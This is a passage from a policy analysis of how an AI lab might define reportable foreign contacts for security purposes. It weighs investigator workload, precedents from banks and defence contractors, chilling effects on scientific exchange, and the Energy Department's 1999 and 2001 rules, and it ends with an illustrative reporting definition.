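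The company must also report damaging information about its own cleared employees, but the regulation forbids basing those reports on "rumor or innuendo". It sets no such limit on reports of suspicious contacts, where the contact need only suggest an attempt at exploitation. It would be sensible for a lab to copy this difference, so that employees can report vague worries about strangers without similar worries about a colleague ending up in that colleague's file.

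Neither the Australian protocol nor the American regulation defines exactly when a contact becomes suspicious, but examples can help people judge. An engineer who has heard how Xu's lectures worked might recognise a similar invitation when it arrives. Far fewer engineers would have known what to look for in March 2017, a year before Xu's arrest.

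## When does a definition produce more reports than investigators can use?

A definition produces too many reports when investigators spend so long on innocent contacts that they can't properly examine the few real approaches. Because approaches are rare and innocent contacts are common, this can happen even if employees report only one innocent contact in 50. American banks, which must report suspicious transactions, file millions of reports a year, few of which lead to an investigation. Defence contractors report far fewer suspicious contacts, and officials take a much larger share of those reports seriously.

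### The arithmetic of rare approaches

The precision of a definition is the share of reports that concern a real approach. It depends on four numbers:

precision = sA / (sA + fN)

- A is the number of real approaches in a year.
- N is the number of innocent contacts.
- s is the share of approaches that employees report.
- f is the share of innocent contacts that they report.

The fraction is the number of useful reports divided by the number of all reports. It depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all contacts that are approaches. If there are 10,000 innocent contacts for every approach, a rule that flags only 2% of innocent contacts produces 200 false reports for every approach, even if it catches most approaches. The base rate is easy to forget because such a rule sounds accurate.

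The figures in this example are assumed. A lab employs 2,000 researchers who each have 60 foreign contacts a year, the rough estimate for someone who publishes and travels. Of these 120,000 contacts, 12 are approaches. An investigator needs 30 minutes per report and works 1,800 hours a year.

| Rule | Reports a year | Approaches reported | Precision | Investigators' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every contact | 120,000 | 12 | 1 in 10,000 | 60,000 hours, about 33 full-time staff |
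| Declare five continuing relationships each | 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 2,500 | 5,000 hours, about 3 staff |
| Conduct triggers, with 0.2% of innocent contacts reported | about 248 | 8 | 1 in 31 | about 124 hours |
| Conduct triggers, with 2% of innocent contacts reported | about 2,400 | 8 | 1 in 301 | about 1,200 hours |

Conduct triggers are specified behaviours by the other person that make a contact reportable, such as pressing for unpublished details. In the third row, they catch 8 of the 12 approaches, so s is two-thirds and sA is 8. The false reports, fN, are 0.2% of 119,988, or about 240.

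Reporting every contact would in theory catch all 12 approaches, but handling the reports would occupy as many people as Anthropic had hired for all its counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026. The second rule is poor at detecting approaches, though its main purpose is to show who might have leverage over an employee.

From a researcher's point of view, the last two rows differ less than they seem to. Each researcher reports an innocent person about once every eight years at 0.2%, and slightly more than once a year at 2%. Neither rate sounds excessive, and a vague phrase in the rule or an alarming training session could easily move a lab from 0.2% to 2%.

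The number of approaches is the weakest assumption, because no lab publishes that figure. If employees reported 0.2% of innocent contacts and two-thirds of approaches, about 1 in 361 reports would concern an approach with one approach a year, and 1 in 4 would with 120. The ranking of the rules would stay the same because it depends only on the ratio of s to f. If employees are as likely to report an innocent contact as an approach, the reports are no more informative than a random sample of contacts.

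Thirty minutes may also be too little. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, told the US Treasury in 2024 that banks took 21.41 hours on average to complete one suspicious activity report, ten times the official estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. That figure is for the people who investigate the customer and write the report, but a lab's team would have similar work on any contact it took seriously. At 21.41 hours each, 248 reports would occupy three people, and 2,400 would need nearly 29.

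High precision isn't enough by itself, because a rule that produced only one report a year, about a real approach, would have perfect precision but miss the other 11. Catching one more attempt to steal a training method is worth many half-hours spent on false reports, so a lab should estimate how many false reports its team can examine well and then catch as many approaches as possible within that limit.

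### Why banks cry wolf

A bank sees more of its customers' behaviour than the government does, just as a researcher sees more of a conversation than the security team does. US law requires banks to report suspicious transactions, and regulators fine banks for failing to report but not for reporting a customer who turns out to be honest. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built an economic model of the effects of these incentives.

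In the model, a bank handles one transfer, which is money laundering with probability α. The bank pays to monitor the transfer, receives a high or low signal that is correct with probability δ, and then decides whether to report. The government sees whether the bank reports, but not the signal, and chooses how hard to investigate. If the government successfully prosecutes the transfer as laundering and the bank had not reported it, the bank pays a fine.

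After a high signal, the probability of laundering is αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)). This is the precision formula with s = δ and f = 1 − δ. If one transfer in 10,000 is laundering and the signal is right 99% of the time, about one high signal in 102 is correct.

In the model, when the fine for failing to report is moderate, the bank reports transfers with high signals but not those with low ones. Above a certain level, the fine makes it too risky not to report even a transfer with a low signal, so the bank reports everything. The reports are then worthless because the government can't tell which transfers the bank found suspicious. As fines increase, the chance of a successful prosecution first rises, then falls back to what it would be if the bank reported nothing.

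Takáts found American data that fit this account. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines rose too, but money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This evidence is suggestive at best, because investigators' priorities may have changed after the September 2001 attacks, and Takáts calls it scattered.

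Pressure to report can produce useful reports as well as defensive ones. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Banks filed more reports after inspections, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which fines help until they become excessive.

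A lab that punishes staff only for failing to report gives them the same reason to over-report that banks have. Takáts suggests lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The first two ideas suit a lab better than the third, since a fee or any other burden on reporting might deter an employee who has just received a strange offer and is already nervous about mentioning it. A lab also has an advantage over the government in Takáts's model, because its investigators can ask the employee how worried they are and why.

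### What becomes of the bank reports

Banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives them. FinCEN also received 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which firms must file when a customer deals in more than $10,000 in cash, whether or not they suspect wrongdoing.

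The share of these filings that investigators use depends on what counts as use. Only 11.7% of the investigations that the criminal branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in 2025 began with a filing, but in 88.6% of the investigations, at least one filing concerned the main subject. Agents seem to use the filings mostly to look up subjects they already suspect for other reasons.

Critics argue that this is a poor return. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, estimates that the IRS opened about 2,631 investigations in 2025, based on earlier years, and that about 275 of them originated from financial firms' filings. If his total is right, FinCEN's percentages imply that about 308 did, of which 275 began with a suspicious activity report, or about one for every 17,000 such reports. However, the IRS is only one of 464 agencies that can search the database.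 FinCEN links 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime to these filings but does not specify how many began with one.

The Bank Policy Institute's survey *Getting to Effectiveness* found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of these reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That figure probably understates how often investigators use the reports, because they can read one without contacting the bank, and because the banks that supplied the data would like to file fewer.

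*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a more direct measure for the cash reports. Law enforcement had used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of those filed between 2014 and 2023. Cash reports resemble the reports that would be filed under a rule making every foreign contact reportable, because firms file them without judging whether anything is wrong.

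Nobody has a complete account of how useful the bank reports are. GAO pointed out that the Justice Department's first annual statistics left out two agencies that track some uses of the reports. A lab could keep a more complete account, because the same small team would receive the reports and decide what to do about them, and could record each result.

### Thirty thousand suspicious contacts

US defence contractors provide a closer comparison, because their reports concern people who might want secrets. In August 2025, David Cattler, then director of DCSA, told a conference that the agency had received over 32,000 suspicious contact reports in the previous year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious (Joyce, 2025, *DCSA Director*). Later that month, another DCSA official, Matthew Redding, cited 30,000 contacts a year and 4,000 to 5,000 "credible reports of enemy activity" (quoted in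 Vergun, 2025, *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*).

By these figures, between 1 in 6 and 1 in 11 reports deserves serious attention, compared with only 1 in 31 in the third row of the example. To match 1 in 8, the hypothetical lab would have to keep false reports to about 56 a year, or one from each researcher every 36 years.

The comparison makes the contractors' rule look better than it should, though, because company security officers filter the reports first and many false alarms never reach DCSA. "Serious" and "credible" are also DCSA's own judgements, and the agency doesn't say how many of these contacts turned out to involve a foreign intelligence service. The categories also seem loose, since the two officials gave such different numbers.

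We also can't tell from the totals how many approaches went unreported. DCSA oversees more than 10,000 companies, so it receives an average of about three reports per company each year, though some large contractors must send many more. DCSA urges companies to encourage employees to report suspicious contacts proactively, which suggests that it worries more about getting too few reports than too many. Still, the contractors' experience supports a reporting duty based on suspicious behaviour. Such a duty produces few enough reports for a national agency to sort through, and a fair share of them seem worth picking out.

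### Two overseers for 27,000 research awards

The Pentagon collected more information about researchers' foreign ties than its staff could check. It requires academics whose research it funds to disclose outside funding and affiliations. A coauthor in China isn't enough to disqualify anyone, so someone has to read and judge the disclosures. In May 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that two overseers were not enough for over 27,000 awards, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026). If each award were reviewed once a year, each overseer would have about eight minutes per award.

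When C4ISRNET asked about more staff, a Pentagon official pointed to a January 2026 order. The order requires the department's AI office to find tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring" and to create a common database of research grants. It also calls for a year-long assessment of the damage from selected research projects, including some that a House committee had flagged partly using AI.

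The committee alleged in its September 2025 report that the Pentagon had subsidised 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. University representatives told C4ISRNET about mistakes in the report. The committee had named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. The committee had also treated a paper by an author with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded, but the paper only referred to work that the US military had funded.

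Two errors among 1,400 papers don't establish an error rate, and today's AI models are much better than those of September 2025. But Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities said human investigators had made the same mistakes under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration's campaign of prosecutions over links to China. They used coauthorship, affiliation and nationality as proxies for risk, and mistook old ties for current ones. An AI system that works from publication records and affiliations could repeat these errors, no matter how well it reads them.

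Other experts disagreed about how much to leave to software. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst, would use it for laborious tasks such as comparing names in disclosure forms with blacklists, and have people check the results. Comparing names should become a larger task, because in July 2026 the Pentagon published an updated list of 130 foreign institutions that it accuses of raising the risk that others will misappropriate US-funded research, according to Fortune (2026). Cattler, who had left DCSA by then, was more enthusiastic. He said automation could direct people to the important information among many duplicate alerts, though he too wanted human analysts to assess context and intent.

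Some of the Pentagon's difficulty came from missing documents, which faster reading, even by software, cannot fix. About 80% of the Air Force funding transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships.

### Can software make large volumes harmless?

The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that people no longer need to read every report. If AI cut an investigator's time per report from 30 minutes to one, the hypothetical lab could process all 120,000 contacts in 2,000 hours, which is roughly one person's job. The security team's workload alone would then no longer be a good reason to reject the broadest rule. But researchers would still have to write the reports, which at ten minutes each would take 20,000 hours a year, the working time of 11 people.

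But the software can improve precision only by telling approaches from innocent contacts, not by reading faster. If it flagged 90% of approaches and 1% of innocent contacts, it would pass about 1,200 reports to investigators, few enough for them to examine, and one in 112 would concern an approach. Precision would be lower than with conduct triggers at the 0.2% rate, but the reports would include nearly 11 of the 12 approaches instead of eight.

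Software can achieve a 1% error rate only if the reports contain details that distinguish approaches from innocent contacts. Under a rule that covers every contact, a typical report might record that a researcher met someone at a poster session, discussed training methods and swapped email addresses. That description fits a curious doctoral student and a skilled elicitor equally well. If nothing in the reports distinguishes them, software that flags 1% of innocent contacts will also flag only 1% of approaches. It would then catch about one approach every eight years, and precision would still be 1 in 10,000.

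Software can add information that the researcher didn't have by checking within seconds whether a professor exists, whether the employer is real and whether a profile photograph appears elsewhere under another name. These checks would expose careless impostors and are a good reason to use AI on the reports that a lab receives. They would have done less against the lecture invitation from Nanjing, which was arranged with help from inside a real university. The suggested lecture topic was more revealing, but an investigator would learn about it only if the rule or the form prompted the engineer to mention it.

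Automation may also increase the number of reports. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to cause a surge in banks' suspicious activity reports over the next two to four years, and expects those reports to vary in quality and create more noise for law enforcement. Researchers could similarly use an AI assistant to turn their calendars into contact reports. The security team would then receive a report on every meeting, but the calendar probably wouldn't include the detail that made one feel odd.

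### Several weak reports about one stranger

The case for broad collection is that a contact may look harmless until someone compares it with others. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* quotes Guy Ficco, chief of the IRS's criminal branch, calling bank filings "essential puzzle pieces" for identifying patterns. Redding made a similar point about contractors, whose credible reports DCSA combines into an annual threat assessment. The assessment identifies the technologies, companies and people at risk, which no single company could work out from its own reports.

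Investigators are reluctant to give up reports. Doubling the dollar thresholds for bank reports would have reduced filings of suspicious activity reports by 21% and cash reports by 65% in 2018, according to FinCEN figures cited by GAO. Law enforcement agencies objected that they would lose intelligence and that their investigations would suffer, which may be true, but they don't bear the cost of filing the reports.

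A broad rule can make a lab's security team more likely to receive multiple reports about the same person. Suppose a stranger sounds out five researchers, behaving only slightly oddly with each. If each researcher independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the team has about a 26% chance of receiving at least two reports. If a broad rule raises each researcher's chance to 90%, the team is almost certain to receive at least two. A precision figure that treats each report separately leaves out this benefit.

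The team still has to notice that the reports concern the same stranger, which would be hard under the broadest rule. If each of the 2,000 researchers had 40 foreign conversations a year at the two big conferences, they would report 80,000 conversations. Those conferences have about 31,000 foreign attendees, assuming two-thirds of all attendees work outside the United States. The average foreign attendee would therefore appear in two or three reports, and a popular professor in dozens, so a repeated name would mean nothing. But a name that appeared twice among 248 reports of odd behaviour would stand out immediately, provided the stranger used the same name each time.

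Even an agency with a national view can struggle to find patterns. In 2026 GAO found that DCSA had a small workforce and that its IT system lacked the analytic capabilities to make risks and regional trends easier to identify. GAO was examining how DCSA inspects contractors' premises, but the same shortage of people and tools would limit any search for connections among contact reports.

A lab can also look for a pattern after the first good report. Once one engineer has reported the woman from the gym, the security team can circulate her description and ask who else has met her. Colleagues who saw no reason to report a friendly stranger may remember her if the team asks within a few weeks. Some will have forgotten, though, and anyone she has already recruited will probably keep quiet.

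## How far do such rules discourage scientific exchange?

Nobody seems to have measured how much scientific exchange a duty to report foreign contacts discourages by itself. The closest evidence comes from the US investigations of scientists with ties to China, which the government expanded in 2018. Afterwards, citations of work by American life scientists who had collaborated with China fell by about 10% relative to citations of similar colleagues' work. A lab's contact rule would probably do less damage, because researchers would have much less to fear from it. But a vague rule could still make them avoid useful conversations. The US nuclear weapons laboratories introduced a vague rule in 1999, and it caused so much confusion that the government replaced it within two years.

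### Four reasons to skip a conversation

The simplest deterrent is paperwork. Reporting all 60 foreign contacts might take only ten hours a year, but researchers decide about one conversation at a time, and they can avoid each report by skipping the conversation. A researcher may be willing to spend half an hour having coffee with a stranger from Seoul, but not if it also means filling out a form, especially since the researcher does all the paperwork for a benefit shared with the lab.

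Researchers may also fear that a report will start an investigation into them. The chance may be tiny, but an employee who loses access to a model may be unable to work, and an employee who loses a job while on a work visa may have to leave the country. The security team can promise to treat anyone who reports a contact as a witness, but a researcher who has never dealt with the team has little reason to trust that promise.

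A report can also harm the person it names. If a researcher reports an old classmate, the classmate's name goes into a file that the lab might later share with the FBI, which could hurt her if she applies for an American visa. To protect her, the researcher might stop writing to her, or keep writing without reporting it. The second choice is worse for the lab, because the security team learns nothing and the researcher has something to hide.

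Uncertainty about what must be reported discourages exchange further. A researcher who doesn't know whether a dinner counts as a reportable contact can report it, ask the security team, or skip it, and only skipping it leaves no record.

Some of the contacts a rule deters would have mattered little, and a few would have been with spies. The hypothetical lab has 120,000 foreign contacts a year, of which 12 are approaches. If a rule deterred one contact in 20, whoever the other person was, the lab would lose about 6,000 innocent contacts and avoid 0.6 approaches on average. Whether that trade-off is a bad one depends on how valuable the 6,000 contacts would have been. Many would have been small talk, but a few might have led to a joint paper or a new colleague.

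### Fear after the China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned academics who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations or income on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen. One of those prosecuted was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later.

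Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities. They found widespread fear:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to conduct research.
- 65% worried about collaborating with China.
- 61% had thought about leaving the United States.
- 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.

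The respondents' reasons for avoiding grants are the most relevant finding for a contact rule. Of the 445 who intended to avoid them, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, while 66% feared that working with Chinese researchers or institutions would put them under suspicion.

The survey probably overstates the fear. Xie and colleagues had no national list to sample from at random, and they warn that the selection of respondents and respondents' wish to give the expected answer probably exaggerated the Initiative's effects. Some of the fear also had other causes. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% of respondents cited government investigations and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence.

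Scientists who consider leaving may not do so. Departures of China-born scientists did rise by 75% after the Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary of the 2023 version of the study by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. But the number returning to China had been growing for years and by 2018 was already three to five times its 2005–2010 level, so the Initiative can explain only part of the increase.

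### Citations fell for people nobody had investigated

In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the resulting investigations involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned money from China or activities there. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the investigations affected scientists more widely.

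Jia and colleagues compared two groups of senior life scientists in the United States: 35,140 who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had published with people in other countries but not with anyone in China. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group changed after 2018. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a pandemic that closed every laboratory, cancels out.

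Citations fell in both groups because recent papers have had less time to be cited. For scientists with ties to China, the yearly average fell 62%, from 384 in 2015–2018 to 147 in 2019–2021. For the others, it fell 58%, from 114 to 48. The first group's average was therefore about 9% lower than if it had fallen at the same rate as the second group's. After adjusting for earlier productivity and Asian heritage, Jia and colleagues put the difference at about 10%. The number of medical and life science papers fell by only about 2%.

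The 214 known cases can't directly account for the decline. Even if all of those scientists belonged to the first group, they would make up only 0.6% of it. The decline was also no larger at universities with publicly reported investigations than elsewhere. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some thought it risky to combine such projects with US grants, because any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. They also had to keep consulting administrators about constantly changing rules.

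The interviews also suggested causes other than fear. Two scientists had lost their NIH funding for several years, and others had lost access to Chinese students, equipment and collaborators. China's pandemic restrictions may have contributed too, though the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of research quality. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Flynn and colleagues, which found that Chinese authors cited American authors less after the Initiative. Some of the 10% may therefore reflect Chinese authors' reluctance to cite American work rather than a change in its quality.

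Aghion and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had often worked with Americans to those who had often worked with Europeans. After 2018, relative to the second group, the first group's citations fell by 6% and its number of papers in leading journals fell by about 9%. A similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect, so the size is uncertain.

Aghion and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading US universities. Among scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, given by 61%, was that they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative.

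Not all of this lost collaboration was a mistake. Joint technical research between the US and China peaked in 2019. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian security think tank ASPI, treats the decline since then as a sign that policies against Chinese exploitation of foreign research are working. None of the studies separates projects that gave away something sensitive from harmless ones. Since the term "chilling effect" covers only the loss of lawful and useful exchange, the total decline in collaboration is an upper limit on the chilling effect.

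### How much carries over to a contact rule?

These studies measure the effects of prosecutions, funding inquiries and political tension. None of the scientists in them changed their behaviour merely because an employer asked for the names of people they had met. A lab can't send anyone to prison or withdraw a federal grant, and it can apply its rule to contacts from every country. So the figures of 10%, 16% and 45% probably overstate the effect of a contact rule.

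Other differences mean the studies may understate how much a contact rule would discourage exchange. The studies count papers, citations and collaborations, so they would miss conversations that never took place. A contact rule may cover friendships and dinners, which scientists did not have to report on grant forms. Many of the scientists studied were senior academics, whose jobs may be more secure than those of lab employees.

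The fear of honest mistakes seems likely to carry over even if the numbers don't, since contact rules also require people to report correctly on matters of judgement. This fear had some basis at the NIH, where 119 scientists, almost half of those investigated, lost their jobs over undisclosed affiliations, patents or grants, according to *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026) by Donovan, who used to handle research security at the White House. A lab that dismissed someone for forgetting to report a dinner could expect similar fear among its staff.

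A few cases can also frighten many people. Researchers at a lab would hear that a colleague had lost access after filing a report, but they might not hear why, and they would have no reason to talk about the hundreds of reports that had no consequences.

The people being reported may become more cautious too. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 31% of respondents felt unsafe partly because others might report their words or actions to the US or Chinese government. Visitors such as the Concordia AI delegation might speak less freely if they knew every host had to report on them. The lab would then learn less about its competitors and Chinese views on safety. Donovan makes a similar point about American science, arguing that with fewer routine conversations, the United States knows less about work in Chinese laboratories.

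Researchers may also change what they work on. Several of the scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed had moved to new topics, and *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats such moves as a way of adapting. At an AI lab, researchers would probably first leave topics that depend on international discussion, including some safety research.

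### The weapons laboratories in 1999

The nearest precedent is a US Department of Energy rule for its staff and contractors, including those at the nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia). In March 1999 Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a physicist whom the government suspected of spying for China. Officials later conceded they lacked the evidence to charge him with espionage. The department tightened security in many ways at once, with plans for polygraph (lie detector) tests, background checks on foreign visitors and, from July, a new duty to report contacts.

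In 1998 these three laboratories received 6,398 foreign visitors and their staff made about 5,800 official trips abroad, according to the National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999). Almost a third of the trips were to "sensitive" countries, which the department considered a security or proliferation risk.

The Associated Press reported that the new duty covered 67,000 people with clearances. They had to report "close and continuing contacts" with nationals of 25 sensitive countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. In August, after employees asked what the phrase meant, the department issued a definition, which Pincus and Loeb (1999) described in their Washington Post article *Isn't It Romantic?* Staff had five days to report a sexual relationship, a shared home or a business tie. They also had to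 report friendships in which the two people discussed "sensitive professional and personal information".

The definition exempted a single sexual encounter if the employee expected no further contact and the other person showed no interest in secrets. A second encounter was reportable even if the employee didn't know the person's name. Scientists mocked the rule. Edward Curran, the department's head of counterintelligence, replied that he had to define contacts "because the scientists said they couldn't do it for themselves". He had a point, since the exemption answered a question that staff had asked. But it covered only sexual encounters, so people who worried about an ordinary scientific friendship still had to work out what "sensitive professional and personal information" meant.

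Curran also said that resistance is a sign that counterintelligence is working, but a pointless rule would provoke resistance too. A senior manager at Los Alamos told Pincus and Loeb that staff had long had to report significant or unusual contacts, and had always been good about reporting those that raised red flags. If so, the new rule may mostly have added reports about contacts that hadn't worried anyone.

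The Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog that opposed the policy, argued that the definition could isolate people. Since nobody can say exactly when a pleasant acquaintance becomes a bond of affection, employees are safer reporting everything. But frequent reports might look bad in an employee's file, so avoiding foreigners altogether is safer still. The group gave no count of friendships that ended. Still, its argument describes the incentives accurately, and an AI researcher faced with the same wording could reason the same way.

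### What the National Academies found

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, formed a committee in 1999 to review the new restrictions. It concluded that severe limits on foreign contact would not serve national security. The laboratories did only 1–2% of the world's research and development, so they depended on research done elsewhere. Most of their own work was unclassified. They also had to recruit good scientists, few of whom wanted to work in isolation.

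The committee knew of no investigation that had traced a recent loss of classified information to scientific exchange with foreigners. It pointed out that the most notorious recent spies, such as the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, were born in the United States. This is only moderately reassuring, because the committee, as a group, had not seen the classified assessments, and elicitation rarely leaves a trace.

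The committee recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning strict protection for the most important secrets and openness about the rest. It wanted managers to define the boundaries of acceptable contact and make sure staff understood them. It also wanted security procedures to be clear and easy to follow, with an understandable purpose. It warned that new guidance on "sensitive but unclassified" subjects was ambiguous and could intrude on conversations barely related to security. An AI lab would have the same problem if it told staff to protect "anything about training".

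Neither the committee nor a November 1999 workshop at Harvard, whose proceedings appear in the Belfer Center's *Secrecy Versus Openness*, assessed the effect of contact reporting separately. At the workshop, Bryan Siebert, a senior Energy Department official, said the new focus on security was having a chilling effect. As evidence, he said that laboratory scientists were publishing fewer unclassified papers and that many employees were afraid because they couldn't tell what they were allowed to discuss in public. Albert Narath, a former director of Sandia, objected to export rules that restricted what scientists could say in front of foreigners, who attended virtually every American technical conference.

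Siebert specifically mentioned polygraphs, and because so many measures began at the same time, nobody could tell how much of the fear came from the contact rule. John Deutch, a former CIA director, thought the concerns about espionage were valid and that the laboratories' directors had paid too little attention to security, but he expected polygraphs and limits on visitors to be largely ineffective.

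### The rewrite of 2001

According to its *Reportable Contacts FAQ*, the Department of Energy eventually dropped the phrase "close and continuing" from its rule because attempts to explain the policy had caused confusion. The department's table of the new requirements is dated 17 April 2001 (Department of Energy, 2001).

| | 1999 rule | 2001 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | "Close and continuing contact" with someone from a sensitive country | Separate tests for professional, personal and financial relationships with people from sensitive countries |
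| Friends | Reportable if there is affection or obligation, or if the two discuss sensitive professional and personal information | Reportable if the friendship lasts months or years and involves private information or emotional bonds |
| Relatives | Reportable | Exempt unless a foreign intelligence service may be involved |

Under the new rule, staff still had to report professional contacts with people from sensitive countries, but an ordinary trip report could cover them, so a scientist who met ten Russians at a conference didn't need to fill in ten forms. Staff also had to report anyone, American or foreign, who sought classified or sensitive information without permission.

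The department gave employees examples as well as definitions. Parents who chat with a foreign family at their children's football matches do not have to report the contact. An employee who tells a friend from a sensitive country about his failing marriage, and relies on that friend for support, must report the friendship. An employee who has known a Chinese citizen since graduate school must report the relationship once, and again only if something changes, for example if the friend offers money for advice.

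Several provisions protected the foreigner. Employees were not supposed to ask someone's nationality if asking would be unnatural. Green card holders were exempt from reporting unless there was some sign of intelligence involvement. An employee who wasn't sure whether a friend had a green card was supposed to report the friend, but the Department of Energy would delete the report if the friend turned out to have one. In its explanation of the policy, the department also promised annual reviews to ensure it kept only authorised information.

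Sandia National Laboratories' current "substantive contact" rule uses part of this wording and covers many more scientific friendships than the 2001 rule did.

### Do clear rules reassure researchers?

Supporters argue that explicit rules can reduce fear even though they add a duty to report. Without a rule, a cautious researcher has to guess what the security team will think of a dinner with a Chinese professor. If a rule exempts such dinners, the researcher has permission to go and can cite it if a manager later objects.

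The 1999 rule shows that vague wording can confuse even people who have worked with secrets for years. Donovan has seen a similar problem at universities, where administrators who don't know whether they may take part in a project often choose the most cautious option. He argues that unclear rules, together with a culture of fear, make universities more likely to exclude people of certain ethnic backgrounds from work that has little to do with national security. The director of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which represents many of the scientists most affected by the investigations, favours written policies. She said they increase transparency and reduce racial bias, according to *Pandora's Box*, a column on the politics of health research.

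These informed opinions agree, but nobody seems to have compared researchers' fear or foreign contact before and after a rule became clearer. The department's rewrite would have been a good opportunity to do this, since the same laboratories had a confusing rule and then a better one. In its documents, the department explains why it changed the rule but gives no figures on whether staff felt safer or met more foreigners afterwards.

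Even a clear rule can discourage exchange if it covers too much. A rule that researchers must report every conversation with a foreigner is clear, but it gives them good reason to avoid foreign colleagues at conferences. A public list of sensitive countries is also clear, but employees from those countries learn from it that their employer regards their friends as a risk.

Clear rules also don't help much if people fear what happens after they report. The employee with the failing marriage knows that the 2001 rule requires him to give a counterintelligence officer the name of the only person he can talk to. He might reasonably want to know who will read the report, how long they will keep it, and whether it could affect his friend's next visa application.

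## What could a workable definition say, and how could a lab test it?

A workable definition could exempt most contacts, ask staff to declare a few close relationships once, and require prompt reports when anyone, foreign or not, behaves in specified ways. Research for the US Defense Department found that employees were willing to report serious matters but unsure which ones counted, so a short list of reportable behaviors with examples should help. Later research for the department showed that even serious events often go unreported, so a lab would need to test its wording on its own staff.

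### An illustrative definition

The definition below is an illustration that no lab has adopted. The idea of declaring a relationship once comes from the Energy Department's 2001 rule, and the deadline of two working days comes from Sandia. The third part follows the regulation for US defence contractors, under which a suspicious approach is reportable whatever the person's nationality.

> Part 1. You do not have to report:
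>
> - conversations at conferences, talks, online events or social occasions
> - swapping names, work contact details or social media connections
> - work with outside partners on a project in the lab's project log
> - ordinary contact with colleagues
> - looking for another job
>
> These exemptions end if the person does something listed in part 3.
>
> Part 2. Declare a relationship with someone outside the lab if all of these are true:
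>
> - It has lasted six months, or you live together.
> - It involves affection, money or a personal obligation.
> - The person works for or represents a foreign government or armed force, another company that develops advanced AI, or an institution on the lab's list.
>
> Declare it again only if it changes significantly. Public universities, schools and hospitals do not count as part of a government. If you can access model weights or the lab's most sensitive research, also declare any partner, parent, child, brother or sister who lives in a country on the lab's list.
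>
> Part 3. Report within two working days, and before you next deal with the person, if anyone:
>
> - asks again for unpublished information after you have declined
> - asks for files, code or access that they have no right to
> - offers you money, gifts or paid travel for advice, a talk or a paper, unless the lab has already approved the host
> - asks you to break the lab's rules or hide the contact from the lab (keeping a job search private is fine)
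> - turns out to have lied about who they are or whom they work for
> - threatens you or someone close to you
>
> Also report if you realise you have told an outsider something unpublished.
>
> If you are unsure, ask the advice line. If it tells you not to report, you have complied with this policy.

Under part 3, David Zheng would have had to report the paid lecture invitation from Nanjing before he travelled. A researcher would have to report the American consultant in Chicago as soon as the consultant offered money for an hour's advice. The woman at the New York gym is a harder case. She had offered only lunch, so the engineer would have had no duty to report her, but his feeling that something was off would have been a good reason to call the advice line.

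### What to exempt

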